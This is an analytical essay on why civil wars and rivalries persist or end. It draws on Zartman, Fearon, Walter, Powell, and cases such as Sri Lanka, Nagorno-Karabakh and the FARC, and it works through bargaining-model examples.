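Mediators often prefer an explanation by the political scientist William Zartman, because it helps them decide when to step in. According to Zartman, opponents negotiate seriously once they are in a "mutually hurting stalemate", in which each believes that it cannot win and that the deadlock is doing it real harm. They also have to see a possible way out. A recent or approaching disaster helps, because it makes delay look more dangerous.

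As Cox notes, a rivalry that does little damage gives neither side much reason to negotiate, which may explain why limited hostility can last so long. When two governments avoid major wars and keep their armies mostly on their own side of the border, the stalemate becomes bearable, and they lose one of the main reasons to end it.

The usual objection to Zartman's theory is that people recognize a hurting stalemate only after talks succeed. If talks fail, one can always say the stalemate did not hurt enough. Zartman replied that observers can look for signs of a hurting stalemate in advance, for instance in what leaders say, and that it makes negotiation possible without guaranteeing a settlement. This keeps the theory from being circular, but it also means the theory predicts rather little about how conflicts end. Leaders' statements are also imperfect evidence, because leaders who feel exhausted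 have good reason to hide it.

Sri Lanka's civil war looked ripe for settlement before the ceasefire of 2002. The Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam, or Tamil Tigers, had fought since 1983 for a separate state in the north and east of the island. They ran their own courts and police in the areas they held, and neither they nor the government could dislodge the other. In July 2001 the Tigers attacked the country's main airport and destroyed several airliners, and the economy shrank that year. The two sides signed a ceasefire brokered by Norway in February 2002, but the peace talks stalled the following year, and by 2006 the country was back at war.

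### How the Tamil Tigers lost

The Tigers were much weaker by then. In 2004 their eastern commander had broken away with several thousand fighters, and he later sided with the government. Canada and the European Union banned the Tigers in 2006, which made it harder for them to raise money from Tamils abroad. President Mahinda Rajapaksa's government expanded the army and bought weapons from China and elsewhere, while the navy sank ships carrying arms to the Tigers.

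In the 1980s, India might have prevented the Tamil Tigers' defeat. It had armed and trained Tamil militants early in the decade, and in 1987 it pressed Sri Lanka to halt an offensive against them. But the Indian troops then sent to enforce a peace accord ended up fighting the Tigers, and left in 1990. The next year a Tiger suicide bomber killed the former Indian prime minister Rajiv Gandhi. By the final war, India was sharing intelligence with the Sri Lankan navy.

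In the spring of 2009 the Sri Lankan army trapped the remaining Tamil Tiger fighters and a very large number of civilians on a narrow strip of coast. In May it killed the Tigers' leader, Velupillai Prabhakaran, and destroyed the organization. A UN panel of experts later reported that as many as 40,000 civilians might have died in the last months of the war. Western governments had called for a pause in the fighting, but China and Russia opposed putting the war on the Security Council's formal agenda. By then the government had more effective outside protection than the Tigers.

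The Tigers have not returned to war, although many Tamil grievances remain. Because they had lost India's support, nobody with the power to stop the Sri Lankan army wanted to do so once it was strong enough to destroy them. The loss of a patron did not destroy them by itself, since they survived for almost twenty years after it.

### How Nagorno-Karabakh's protection failed

Nagorno-Karabakh depended on outsiders more directly. When the first war ended in 1994, Armenian forces held the region and all or part of seven surrounding districts of Azerbaijan. Armenia supplied money and soldiers. Russia was Armenia's ally, but its treaty commitments didn't extend beyond Armenia to Karabakh, and it also sold weapons to Azerbaijan.

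In the autumn of 2020 Azerbaijan attacked with Turkish support, using many Turkish and Israeli drones. In 44 days it recaptured much of the territory it had lost, including part of Karabakh. Russia then brokered a ceasefire and sent about 2,000 peacekeepers. After that, Armenia could no longer defend the rest of Karabakh, whose survival depended on whether Russia was willing to fight for it.

After February 2022 most of Russia's army was in Ukraine, and Western sanctions made good relations with Azerbaijan and Turkey more valuable to Moscow. In December 2022 Azerbaijanis blocked the only road from Armenia to Nagorno-Karabakh, and the Russian peacekeepers did not reopen it. Each time Russia did not respond, Azerbaijan learned more about what Moscow would tolerate. By the time Azerbaijan launched its one-day offensive in September 2023, the risk of a Russian response must have looked small.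 More than 100,000 people, almost the entire Armenian population of Nagorno-Karabakh, fled within days.

Outside protection had also made a settlement less likely while it lasted, because it let the Armenians of Karabakh refuse terms they could not have refused on their own. Before 2020 they might have traded the surrounding districts for some form of self-rule, but Smetana and Ludvík mention little domestic support for any concession. The Armenians also faced a commitment problem, because handing over the districts would have made Azerbaijan stronger. By 2023 they had almost nothing left to trade, and Azerbaijan could defeat them in a day, so it had no need to offer self-rule.

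The two states then found it easier to make peace. In August 2025 their foreign ministers initialled a treaty in Washington. A settlement that had been unattainable for three decades became feasible after one party to the conflict ceased to exist.

Both cases ended in elimination, so they are a biased sample. Georgia, by contrast, has not recovered Abkhazia or South Ossetia, which Russia still protects.

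### Luttwak's case for letting wars run

In a 1999 article, *Give War a Chance*, the strategist Edward Luttwak argued that wars bring peace when one side wins or both are exhausted. If outsiders impose a ceasefire before then, he argued, both sides use the time to recover, recruit and rearm. He thought peacekeepers and refugee camps can have a similar effect, because they spare the losing side from having to accept defeat.

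Some of the evidence supports this. Roy Licklider's 1995 study of civil wars since 1945 found that about half of negotiated settlements broke down into renewed war, compared with about 15 per cent of military victories. Suzanne Werner and Amy Yuen found in a 2005 study of wars between states that ceasefires were less durable when outsiders had pressed the two sides to stop. Among Oh's older cases, only one of the eight rivalries that ended with a shift in power by 1955 later resumed, the one between China and Japan, but all three that ended without such a shift did.

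The pattern doesn't hold for Oh's more recent cases. Egypt's peace with Israel and Peru's with Ecuador have lasted without any great change in relative power, while the Soviet collapse did not prevent a new rivalry between the United States and Russia. The comparison between victories and settlements is also unfair to settlements, because they are negotiated in conflicts that neither side could win. Outright victories tend to happen when one side was much stronger to begin with, and the loser is too weak to start another war.

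Peacekeepers tend to go where peace is most fragile. After accounting for this, Virginia Page Fortna found that their presence cut the risk of another war by more than half. This finding is hard to reconcile with Luttwak's view of peacekeeping, but it does not refute his argument about premature ceasefires.

Licklider also found that in wars over ethnic or religious identity, mass killing was more likely after a victory than after a settlement. Anyone who thinks Sri Lanka's victory has been more durable than any likely agreement still has to weigh that against the deaths in the war's final months.

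Luttwak also assumes that war can produce a decisive outcome. A war fought to the finish between India and Pakistan could become nuclear. Elsewhere, a victory may settle less than it seems to. Armenia won in 1994 but lost all its gains within thirty years. The 2003 invasion of Iraq ended a frozen conflict in a few weeks, but American troops then spent years fighting insurgents.

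## Why some civil wars and insurgencies last for decades

Some rebel groups survive for half a century, even though the governments they fight usually have far more soldiers and money. In *Why Do Some Civil Wars Last So Much Longer than Others?*, Fearon (2004) looked for the reason by comparing 128 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999. A quarter of them lasted two years or less, and another quarter lasted at least twelve.

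The long wars help explain why so many were going on at once. On average, about 2.3 civil wars began each year and about 1.85 ended. Over 55 years, that difference left about 25 wars still going on when the data end. But the number in progress had peaked at 44 in 1994 and then fallen, so for a few years wars must have ended faster than they began. In 1999, the average war in progress had lasted almost 16 years.

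### When a civil war begins and ends

Fearon counted a conflict as a civil war if a state and an organized group fought for control of the government or a region, or over government policy. The fighting had to kill at least 1,000 people in total, at least 100 a year on average and at least 100 on each side. He dated the start of a war to the first year with 100 deaths, or to an earlier violent event that led to the later fighting. He dated its end to a military victory, wholesale demobilization, or a truce or peace agreement followed by at least two years of peace. If a main party dropped out and the others fought on, as in Somalia after the fall of Siad Barre in 1991, he counted the later fighting as a new war.

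These rules matter most for the longest wars. In north-east India and the southern Philippines, several years could pass with little killing but no agreement, and the war was still coded as ongoing. A rule that ended a war after two quiet years would split some of the longest wars into several short ones, much as lists of rivalries depend on the rule for when a rivalry ends. Many conflicts lack the reliable yearly death counts needed to apply such a rule.

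Unfinished wars are another difficulty, because their final length is unknown. Counting them as ending in 1999 gives a median war length of 5.5 years and a mean of 8.8. Fearon instead estimated how long they would continue, using a hazard model like Bennett's for rivalries, which raised the median to 7.1 years and the mean to 11.1.

The latest release of the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, *UCDP* (2026), lists 65 conflicts in 2025 with a state on at least one side, the most since its records began in 1946. Eight were between states, leaving 57 others. According to *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026), the 65 conflicts took place in only 35 countries, so some governments must be fighting several opponents at once.

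These totals are not comparable with the 44 wars of 1994, because Uppsala includes conflicts with as few as 25 battle deaths in a year. They also don't show whether more wars are starting or fewer are ending. Some current wars have lasted for decades. Karen rebels have fought the government of Myanmar since 1949, and communist rebels have fought the Philippine government since 1969. However, the Kurdistan Workers' Party announced in May 2025 that it would dissolve, after four decades of war with Turkey.

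### Five kinds of civil war

Fearon sorted the wars by length and found five features that stood out among the shortest or the longest. For each feature, the last column of the table gives the estimated median length of a war that has only that feature, with a 95 per cent confidence interval.

| Kind of war | Cases | Median (years) | Mean (years) | Median with no other listed feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
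| Coups and popular revolutions | 22 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 (1.6 to 3.8) |
| Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union | 13 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 2.5 (1.5 to 4.3) |
| Wars against colonial empires | 13 | 4.7 | 7.3 | 5.3 (3.3 to 8.4) |
| "Sons of the soil" wars | 21 | 23.2 | 33.7 | 23.9 (13.3 to 43) |
| Rebels funded by contraband | 17 | 28.1 | 48.2 | 19.8 (10 to 39.1) |
| None of these | 47 | | | 7.7 (6 to 9.9) |

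Coups usually end quickly, whether they set off mass defections from the government or fail. Most of the wars in eastern Europe followed the collapse of communism, and Fearon suggests that they were short because strong outside powers helped rebels defeat weak new states. But in some of these wars, the fighting stopped without a settlement. The war in Abkhazia, for example, counts as three years long, although the conflict has been frozen ever since.

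The evidence on colonial wars is weaker. To test whether distance made them too expensive to continue, Fearon added nine other wars in territory separated from the capital by sea or foreign land. The estimated effect was not statistically significant.

In a "sons of the soil" war, an ethnic minority on the edge of a country fights state-backed migrants from the majority group over land, or fights the state over its control of local fuel and minerals. The Nagas in north-east India, the Moros in the southern Philippines and the Tamils in Sri Lanka have fought such wars. Fearon attributes the length of these wars to a commitment problem. A weak government might offer the region autonomy, but once it recovers, the migrants and their supporters will press it to break the promise. Not all of these wars are long; one fought by the Tuaregs in Mali lasted six years.

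Opium, diamonds or cocaine can pay for a rebellion for as long as the trade continues. The average duration of 48 years for wars funded this way is not very reliable, since the data cover only 55 years and ten of the seventeen wars hadn't ended. Causation may also run the other way. Fearon suggests that any rebel group that survives long enough may eventually take up drug trafficking.

Fearon acknowledges a more general weakness in the method. He chose the categories by inspecting the same wars he then analysed, so it is not surprising that the effects are large and mostly significant. He wrote that it would have been better to set aside a random third or half of the cases to check whether the patterns held. The method probably does not account for the whole gap between roughly 24 years and 8, but the exact figures are not very reliable.

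In the raw data, the chance that a war will end falls slightly with each year. Once the model includes the five features, that chance rises with each year, and a war is about 16 per cent more likely to end in its twentieth year than in its tenth. The chance probably falls in the raw data because the wars that are easiest to end do so first, as with rivalries.

### Wars too small to be worth winning

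In Fearon's data, the more familiar factors of ethnic diversity, income, population and democracy had little or no effect on how long wars lasted once the model included the five features. Ethnic wars lasted about 60 per cent longer than others, but mostly because some of them were "sons of the soil" wars.

The expected length of a war falls from 15 years when it kills about 500 people a year to 8 years when it kills about 39,000. But this difference also disappears once the model accounts for "sons of the soil" wars, which are usually small. Fearon infers that the rebels in these wars are hard to eliminate and threaten the government too little to make the effort worthwhile.

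Cunningham, Gleditsch and Salehyan make a similar argument in *It Takes Two* (2009), using data on each pair of government and rebel group. Strong rebels tend to fight short wars and win concessions. Weak rebels can fight for much longer if they operate in remote areas, where the army can't defeat them but they can't force the government to make concessions. Most of today's conflicts are also small. Uppsala University counted 65 in 2025, and only 13 of them caused 1,000 or more battle deaths that year.

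As in the low-cost rivalries that Cox describes, the government has little reason to negotiate. Most of the harm falls on people in the war zone, who usually have little influence over when the fighting stops.

### More parties, longer wars

Many civil wars have more than two sides. *Veto Players and Civil War Duration* (Cunningham 2006) tests whether this affects how long they last, using monthly data on the parties to each war. A veto player is a party that has to approve a settlement for the war to end. The more veto players there are, the fewer settlements all of them will accept. If each party would accept half of all possible deals, independently of the others, two parties would agree on a quarter of the deals and four would agree on a sixteenth. Each party also has to guess what several others will accept, and has a reason to hold out because the last signature is worth the most.

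Cunningham, in *Barriers to Peace in Civil Wars*, found the same pattern in more than 200 wars since the Second World War. *The effects of veto players on conflict severity* (Cunningham 2012) reports that a war with four veto players was nearly four times as likely to last thirteen years as a war with two. Part of this pattern could be reverse causation, because rebel groups often split during a long war. Monthly data help because they show how many parties there were before a war ended or failed to end, but a war that is hard to settle for some other reason may still produce more splits.

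Foreign states can also be veto players. *Blocking Resolution* (Cunningham 2010) found that wars last substantially longer when a state intervenes to pursue its own goals. This effect is much larger than the effect of outside intervention in general, so help that only strengthens one side may do little to prolong a war.

Egypt's intervention in North Yemen in the 1960s is an example. President Nasser sent at least 40,000 soldiers to support a new republican government, partly to extend Egyptian influence in Arabia. Saudi Arabia then financed the royalist rebels because it feared Nasser's intentions. Egypt withdrew after Israel defeated it in 1967, and the Yemenis reached a settlement in 1970.

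### The danger of disarming

Two parties to a civil war may be unable to end it even if they agree on everything else, because one or both must give up their armies. Rival states can sign a treaty and keep their forces at the border. Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, argues that this difference is the main reason why 55 per cent of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 ended in a negotiated settlement, but only 20 per cent of civil wars did. Disarming in stages doesn't solve the problem, because at some point a group becomes too weak to defend itself, and its opponent can wait until then to attack.

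Walter examined 41 civil wars, 17 of which involved serious negotiations. In six, an outside power guaranteed the safety of the two sides while they carried out the agreement, and all six settlements lasted at least five years. Of the eleven negotiations without a guarantee, only two succeeded, in Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970. In neither case did the parties have to disband large, loyal armies of their own.

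The end of white rule in Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, shows why fighters care so much about their security after a peace deal. Robert Mugabe, one of the rebel leaders, said he would rather let the white prime minister, Ian Smith, have every seat in parliament than let him keep the army. The rebels signed in 1979 only after Britain agreed to station 1,200 Commonwealth troops in the country, including at the camps where the rebels were to assemble.

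The record of six out of six is less impressive than it looks, because two of the cases are in Lebanon, where large foreign forces imposed order. Walter counted such forces as a guarantee if they brought peace, which builds the result into the definition. Most historians would also say that Lebanon's civil war lasted until 1990 rather than ending in 1976. Without the Lebanese cases, the comparison is four out of four against two out of eleven. A difference that large would arise by chance only about 1 per cent of the time, but outside powers may prefer to guarantee agreements that already look likely to hold.

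Separatist wars also fit the theory badly. If disarming is the main obstacle, rebels who could keep their army and territory should find it easier to settle, but only one of Walter's seven separatist wars ended in a settlement. Walter argues that governments fear looking weak to other opponents if they give up land. That is plausible, but it means a guarantor can solve only part of the problem.

### Sanctuaries and sponsors

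*How Insurgencies End* (2010), by Ben Connable and Martin Libicki of RAND, which does much of its research for the US military, covers 89 insurgencies. The median length was ten years, and 17 lasted at least twenty. Governments won 28 and lost 26, while 19 had mixed outcomes and 16 were ongoing or inconclusive. The researchers coded the cases partly from their own knowledge and warned that their findings are only correlations.

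Of the insurgencies in RAND's data that lasted at least twenty years and ended in a clear victory, governments won seven and rebels three. Ten cases are too few to establish that time favours governments, but they cast doubt on the claim, common in writing on guerrilla war, that insurgents win simply by not losing.

A sanctuary is a place where rebels can train, rest and store supplies out of the army's reach. When another country willingly provided one, the rebels won 20 of the 32 insurgencies that had a clear winner. Without any sanctuary, they won three of 16. Four of the 46 insurgencies with a willing host were unfinished, compared with eight of the 29 without a sanctuary. A willing host may therefore do more to help rebels win than to prolong the fighting, though the unfinished wars may just have started later.

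Losing outside support can end an insurgency quickly. According to RAND, rebels with a state sponsor won about two insurgencies for every one they lost, but those whose sponsor withdrew completely won one for every four they lost. Communist rebels in Greece lost access to Yugoslavia in July 1949, and their war ended later that year. By then the Greek army had also improved a good deal, and the rebels were easier to attack because they were trying to hold ground.

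### The FARC in Colombia

In 1958, Colombia's Liberal and Conservative parties ended their war by agreeing to share power between themselves, but armed communist peasants remained in a few remote areas. In May 1964 the army attacked one of these areas, Marquetalia, and the survivors founded the group that became the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia, or FARC. For almost two decades the group was too weak to threaten the capital and operated in mountains and jungle where the state had hardly any presence. The government could tolerate the rebels, and had little reason to spend the money needed to destroy them or to offer them much.

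Cocaine then made the FARC far more dangerous. From the early 1980s the group taxed coca growers and traffickers, and it grew from perhaps 2,000 fighters to around 17,000 by the end of the century. Fearon codes Colombia as a contraband war that had lasted 37 years by 2000. But the war had already gone on for almost twenty years when drug money became important, so cocaine can't explain why it lasted until then. It does help explain why the FARC could keep fighting after the Soviet Union collapsed and many other Latin American guerrillas made peace.

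The first serious attempt at a settlement made the FARC less willing to disarm. The FARC agreed to a ceasefire in 1984 and helped found a legal party, the Patriotic Union, the following year. Paramilitaries, drug traffickers and members of the security forces then killed many of the party's members, including two presidential candidates. Colombia's special peace tribunal later counted more than 5,700 people killed or disappeared. The FARC, which had kept its weapons, went on fighting.

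Another guerrilla group, M-19, took the risk of disarming in 1990. Gunmen murdered its leader, Carlos Pizarro, within weeks, but its party still won a large share of the seats in the assembly that wrote Colombia's new constitution. The FARC could have taken hope from this result, but it had cocaine income and a jungle refuge that M-19 lacked, so it could wait for better protection. Mistrust was therefore a much greater obstacle for the FARC than it would have been for a poorer group near the cities.

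During peace talks from 1999 to 2002, the Colombian government withdrew its troops from an area about the size of Switzerland. The FARC used the area to strengthen itself, and the talks collapsed. Colombia then expanded its army with American money and equipment. By 2012 the FARC had lost about half its fighters and several of its leaders, one of them in a raid on a camp across the border in Ecuador. It could still survive, but it had no realistic hope of taking power.

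The Colombian government and the FARC negotiated in Havana from 2012, with Cuba and Norway as guarantors. Voters narrowly rejected the resulting accord in October 2016, and Congress approved a revised version the next month. The FARC received ten seats in Congress for two terms. About 7,000 of its fighters gathered in camps and gave their weapons to a United Nations mission.

The UN observers were unarmed and no foreign state promised to intervene if the agreement broke down, so this was not a security guarantee by Walter's definition. Most of the FARC nevertheless disarmed and has not returned to war. The accord therefore seems to be an exception to Walter's rule. The fear behind the rule was still justified, because more than 400 former fighters have since died in targeted killings.

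Some commanders never disarmed, particularly in areas where coca was profitable. Others rearmed in 2019 under Iván Márquez, the FARC's former chief negotiator, who accused the state of betraying the accord. The National Liberation Army, another guerrilla group that dates from 1964, also moved into areas the FARC had left. In January 2025 it fought a FARC splinter group in the coca-growing region of Catatumbo, near Venezuela, and more than 50,000 people fled. The government now faces several smaller organizations, each with its own income, and a settlement with one doesn't bind the others.

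## Formal models of why rational opponents keep fighting

The Colombian government and the FARC fought for half a century, long enough for each to learn how strong the other was. A formal model of such a war has to explain why two well-informed opponents didn't agree on terms that would have spared them the fighting. Powell notes in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* that economists have a similar puzzle about strikes. A union and a firm that eventually settle could have done so before anyone lost pay.

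### Why private information explains short wars better than long ones

A common way to model war is to assume that one side lacks some information. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states dispute a territory worth 100 and that a war would destroy 20 of it. The challenger is either weak, with a 30 per cent chance of winning, or strong, with a 70 per cent chance. Since the winner takes the remaining 80, war is worth 24 to a weak challenger and 56 to a strong one. A defender who knew which it faced would offer exactly that amount and keep the rest, including the 20 that war would have destroyed.

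A defender who doesn't know whether the challenger is weak or strong must choose between a safe offer and a risky one. Offering 56 guarantees peace and leaves the defender 44. Offering 24 leaves it 76 if the challenger is weak, but a strong challenger will go to war, and the defender can then expect only 24. The low offer has the higher expected payoff if the defender thinks there is more than about a 38 per cent chance that the challenger is weak, so a rational defender will sometimes end up in a war that it could have avoided.

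Powell accepts that this can explain how wars begin. But a challenger that turns down 24 has shown that it is strong, so the defender should offer 56 and the war should end. For the war to continue for years, something important has to stay hidden throughout the fighting. The objection matters most for civil wars. According to figures that Powell cites, wars between states from 1816 to 1985 averaged about 15 months, and only six of the 78 lasted at least five years. More than half of the civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted that long.

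Powell also objects that in these models a well-informed state always prefers to make enough concessions to avoid war, however much its opponent wants, because it keeps whatever a war would have destroyed. But a state may decide to fight once it learns what its opponent wants, as Britain did in 1939. Powell therefore recommends models in which both sides know everything relevant and fight anyway, because they can't rely on each other's promises.

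### A government that expects to recover

Fearon built a model of this kind for separatist wars. Each year that the government is strong, it decides how much of a region's revenue and power to share with the region's leaders. Occasionally a shock, such as an economic crisis or the death of a dictator, weakens the government and gives those leaders an opportunity to rebel. Each year of war has three possible results: the rebels win and keep the region permanently, the government wins and peace returns on its terms, or neither wins and both decide whether to keep fighting.

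A weak government would rather share the region than fight for it. But the rebels know that it will probably recover, and that nothing will then make it keep its promise to share. If they expect to lose everything at that point, they may do better to fight while they can. The government expects them to rebel whenever it is weak, so it sees no reason to share anything while it is strong.

A simplified example shows when a deal is possible. The numbers are invented for illustration and are not Fearon's. A region yields 100 a year, and both sides value next year's income at 0.9 of this year's, which makes permanent possession of the region worth 1,000. Fighting costs the rebels 10 a year. Each year they have a 5 per cent chance of lasting victory, worth 900 because it starts to pay a year later, and a 5 per cent chance of final defeat. Otherwise the war continues, which has a 90 per cent chance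 and counts for 0.9, or 0.81 in all. The value of fighting to the rebels is therefore

(0.05 × 900 − 10) / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 184.

The war has a one in ten chance of ending each year, so it lasts ten years on average.

In peace, the government can offer the rebels at most the whole 100 a year, and only until it recovers and takes everything back. If it has a 60 per cent chance of recovering each year, the best possible deal is worth 100 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.4), or about 156. The rebels fight, because fighting is worth 184. If the yearly chance of recovery is 20 per cent, the best deal is worth 357, and the rebels will accept a share of about 52 a year.

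| Yearly chance that the government recovers and takes everything | Most that peace can be worth to the rebels | Share they need each year if fighting is worth 184 | Share they need each year if contraband makes fighting worth 289 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 156 | No deal possible | No deal possible |
| 30% | 270 | 68 | No deal possible |
| 20% | 357 | 52 | 81 |
| None, because the promise is fully binding | 1,000 | 18 | 29 |

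In the first row, the two sides go to war over a shortfall of 28 in a region worth 1,000. The rebels would accept 19 a year forever, and the government would be much better off paying it than fighting, but the rebels have no reason to believe that the payments would continue. A single payment of 184 would prevent the war, if the government could raise the money in the middle of a crisis. A deal also becomes possible if the yearly chance of losing everything falls below about 49 per cent, so an outside power would only need to prevent one breach in five.

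In the last column, the rebels also earn 20 a year from contraband. Fighting is then worth 289 to them, and the highest risk of betrayal they can accept drops from 49 to 27 per cent. They would now reject a deal with a 30 per cent risk, which they would have accepted without the contraband. Both sides would still gain from a binding settlement, but the rebels now require more than the government can credibly promise.

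Fearon's own model is less bleak in one respect. A government that has recovered its strength may keep a deal because it could weaken again and face another rebellion, provided that the next crisis is likely to come soon enough. However, rebels who are defeated may also get another chance, which makes fighting more attractive. Fearon derives the exact condition under which no peaceful arrangement can last: what a strong government could expect from the year after it broke the deal, plus what the rebels could expect from fighting a weak government, exceeds the value of the whole region. This is possible because each side makes its calculation when it is strongest.

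In the model, the average length of a war depends much more on how likely it is that one side or the other will win outright in a given year than on the balance between them. Coup plotters and guerrillas might have the same odds against a government, but a coup succeeds or fails almost at once, while a guerrilla war can go on for years without a decision. If both sides profit from the war, they may keep fighting even when neither has any chance of winning.

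The model also fits the end of the European empires reasonably well. Britain and France probably had the means to fight for most of their colonies, but they let them go without a war because the colonies weren't worth the expense. France did fight for Algeria, where settlers had political influence in Paris, and Portugal fought for Angola, Mozambique and Guinea-Bissau.

### Fighting to prevent a shift in power

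The rebels' choice to fight in the example depends on the assumption that the government recovers in peacetime but not during a war. If it had the same 60 per cent chance of recovering either way, and recovery meant the end of the rebels, fighting would be worth only about 51 to them, and they would accept the deal worth 156.

*Persistent Fighting and Shifting Power* (Powell 2012) models a country where one faction controls the government and is still consolidating the state. The ruling faction can't promise not to exploit the stronger position it will have once it finishes, according to the research project's summary on Grantome, a site that lists research grants. The paper concentrates on how fighting delays that moment.

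In Powell's model, the factions fight when power is shifting rapidly and make deals when it shifts slowly or not at all. In the example, a year's payment can make up for the strength that the rebels expect to lose over the year if the chance of recovery is 20 per cent, but not if it is 60 per cent. A war can therefore end in a settlement when the shift slows, and start again if it speeds up. Fighting early may even reduce the total losses from fighting.

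However, war sometimes strengthens a state, as it did in Colombia after 2002. If the FARC was fighting to stop the state from growing stronger, it was failing for most of its last decade. Continued war might still have been better for the FARC than disarmament, but that would be a different explanation of why it kept fighting.

Qiu (2022), in *Rebel Strategies and the Prospects for Peace*, reverses Powell's problem by assuming that the rebels expect to grow stronger. Rebels can fight as guerrillas, which rarely produces a decisive result but lets them recruit and wear the army down. Once they are strong enough, they can switch to conventional battles. Uganda's National Resistance Army, for example, grew out of a group with 27 armed fighters and later laid siege to army units and attacked major cities.

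A group of 27 can be hard to buy off if its members are patient, because they will want terms that reflect the army they hope to become. A settlement stops them from growing, and the government then has no reason to honour terms meant for a much stronger opponent. Qiu's model could therefore help explain why governments seldom negotiate seriously with new rebel groups. Models like Fearon's, by contrast, seem to imply that a deal should be easiest at this stage, because weak rebels have less to lose and will accept smaller concessions.

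It is unclear whether most new rebels are so hopeful. The FARC stayed weak for almost two decades, and many groups never survive long enough to fight a conventional war. Qiu's model only requires that the chance of growth be valuable enough, but it is hard to measure what a small band of guerrillas expected.

### When accepting an offer reveals weakness

Private information may still explain some long wars if revealing it is dangerous. Fearon (2007), in *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, begins by observing that months or years of a war can pass without a serious offer, meaning one the other side might accept. In most bargaining models, the two sides make serious offers all the time.

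In Fearon's model, a government faces a rebel group that is either too strong for the army to destroy or weak enough that the army has some chance of destroying it each year. Only the rebels know which they are. The government would like to make a modest offer that only a weak group would accept. But accepting it would reveal that the group is weak, and the government could then cut the offer to the least that a weak group would accept. Economists call this the ratchet effect. A weak group does better to refuse, keep fighting and hope that the government eventually takes it for a strong one.

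Since the government can't learn from the rebels' response to its offers, it has to learn from how the fighting goes. Another invented example shows how long this might take. The region yields 100 a year as before, but during the war the government and the rebels each collect 40 and the fighting destroys 20. A strong group won't settle for less than 40 a year, because it can keep collecting that much forever by fighting. A weak group, which has a 20 per cent chance of being wiped out each year, would settle for about 13 once the government knew it was weak.

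Suppose that 80 out of every 100 such groups are weak. After eleven and a half years, the army would have destroyed about 74 of the 80, and only six of the 26 survivors would be weak. By Fearon's formula, the chance of destroying the rebels stops justifying the cost of trying at roughly this point. Until then, the government makes only offers that it knows the rebels will refuse. It then offers 40 a year, and both kinds of group accept.

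The war can last much longer if fighting destroys little. Suppose that the army has only a 5 per cent chance of destroying a weak group each year, fighting destroys only 2 a year, and the rebels still collect 40. The government could rationally keep fighting for almost seventy years. If fighting at those odds destroyed 20 a year, the government would offer the rebels 40 at the outset. The ratchet effect is therefore a better explanation of small insurgencies that governments can tolerate leaving unresolved than of large, ruinous wars.

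Fearon and Jin (2021), in *Armed Conflict Bargaining*, developed the idea further and found that the length of a war depends heavily on what the rebels are hiding. If they are hiding only their own costs of fighting, the war ends quickly. In one example, the war lasts at most three months if the government makes an offer every month, and at most three days if the government makes one every day. The government can't resist improving a rejected offer, so the rebels hold out briefly for a better one and soon get it.

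Hidden military strength has a much larger effect. If a strong group would win 51 per cent of the wars that end in a victory and a weak group 49 per cent, the longest possible war in the monthly example rises from three months to nine. In another example, the army can't defeat a strong group and needs three years on average to defeat a weak one. A war then lasts 3.4 years on average and can last almost nine years. All these figures apply when the government keeps any deal the rebels accept. Fearon and Jin found that delay can remain substantial under this condition even when offers are frequent, whereas Fearon had stated in a 2007 draft that it would almost disappear. If the government can go back on a deal, the war can last even longer.

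This is a good reply to Powell for wars that last several years. It is less convincing for expensive wars that last decades, because a government that has failed to destroy a group for thirty years should have concluded that it cannot.

### When exhaustion makes peace possible

Models in which two sides fight because neither trusts the other's promise to keep the peace also leave it unclear why more fighting should ever allow them to stop. Yet *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev 2007) finds that 67 of the 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended before either side had won a total victory.

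They answer that war destroys the things that make a surprise attack worthwhile. In their main example, two equal sides each have resources of 30 and dispute a prize worth 12. In each round they can agree on a division of everything they have, and then each decides whether to attack without knowing what the other will do. In a battle, each side loses 1, and there is an 18 per cent chance that one side collapses, which ends the war and leaves the other with everything that remains. The two sides share the risk of collapse equally if both attack, but if only one attacks, the other bears all of it.

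Peace is possible only if neither side wants to launch a surprise attack, and the prospect of more fighting if the attack fails is the deterrent. But both sides will make peace as soon as they can, so neither can credibly threaten to keep fighting beyond the next chance to make peace.

By the twelfth round, eleven battles have reduced the total to 50, or 25 for each side. Both know that peace will be possible in the next round, so an attacker risks only one more battle, and a surprise attack is worth 28.3. Since that is more than 25, neither side can trust the other, and they fight again. In the thirteenth round each has 24. If they fail to make peace now, the next opportunity is seven battles away, so a surprise attack is worth slightly less than 24 and peace holds.

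By then the two sides have spent 24 on a dispute over a prize worth 12. Each would have been better off giving up all of it at the start and keeping its 30. But fighting each battle was rational at the time, because they couldn't recover what they had already lost. If they missed the opportunity in the thirteenth round, others would come in rounds 20, 24, 27 and 29, closer together as both sides approached exhaustion.

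The hope of peace can therefore prolong a war. If both sides could commit to fighting until one collapsed, the threat would deter surprise attacks from the sixth round on, and they could make peace then. The model also offers an alternative to Zartman's hurting stalemate. Peace becomes possible when the fighting that would follow a betrayal is long enough to deter it, even if both sides still have a chance of winning.

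But the example doesn't match the historical record very well. Both sides survive twelve battles only about 9 per cent of the time, so roughly nine wars in ten would end in one side's collapse before the first opportunity for peace. Other numbers might give a better match. A more basic problem with applying the model to long rivalries is that resources in it only shrink. India and Pakistan are both much richer than they were in 1947, and the FARC could replace its losses with cocaine money. If fighting doesn't exhaust either side, it won't bring peace closer in the way the model describes.

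### Spirals that start by mistake

*Cycles of Conflict* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky 2014) explains a different pattern, in which hostility between two groups comes and goes. Each generation of a group decides whether to cooperate with the other group. Most would cooperate if they expected the same in return, but they can't rule out that the other group consists of extremists who are always hostile. They sometimes mistake a friendly act for a hostile one, and they know little about what happened before their time.

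A single misreading can start a spiral of conflict. One group mistakenly thinks the other has attacked it and retaliates, and the other takes the retaliation as evidence of extremism. After a while, people realize that a past mistake could easily have started the conflict, so the other side's hostility is weak evidence of its character. One group then tries cooperating. If the other responds in kind, the spiral ends until another misreading starts a new one.

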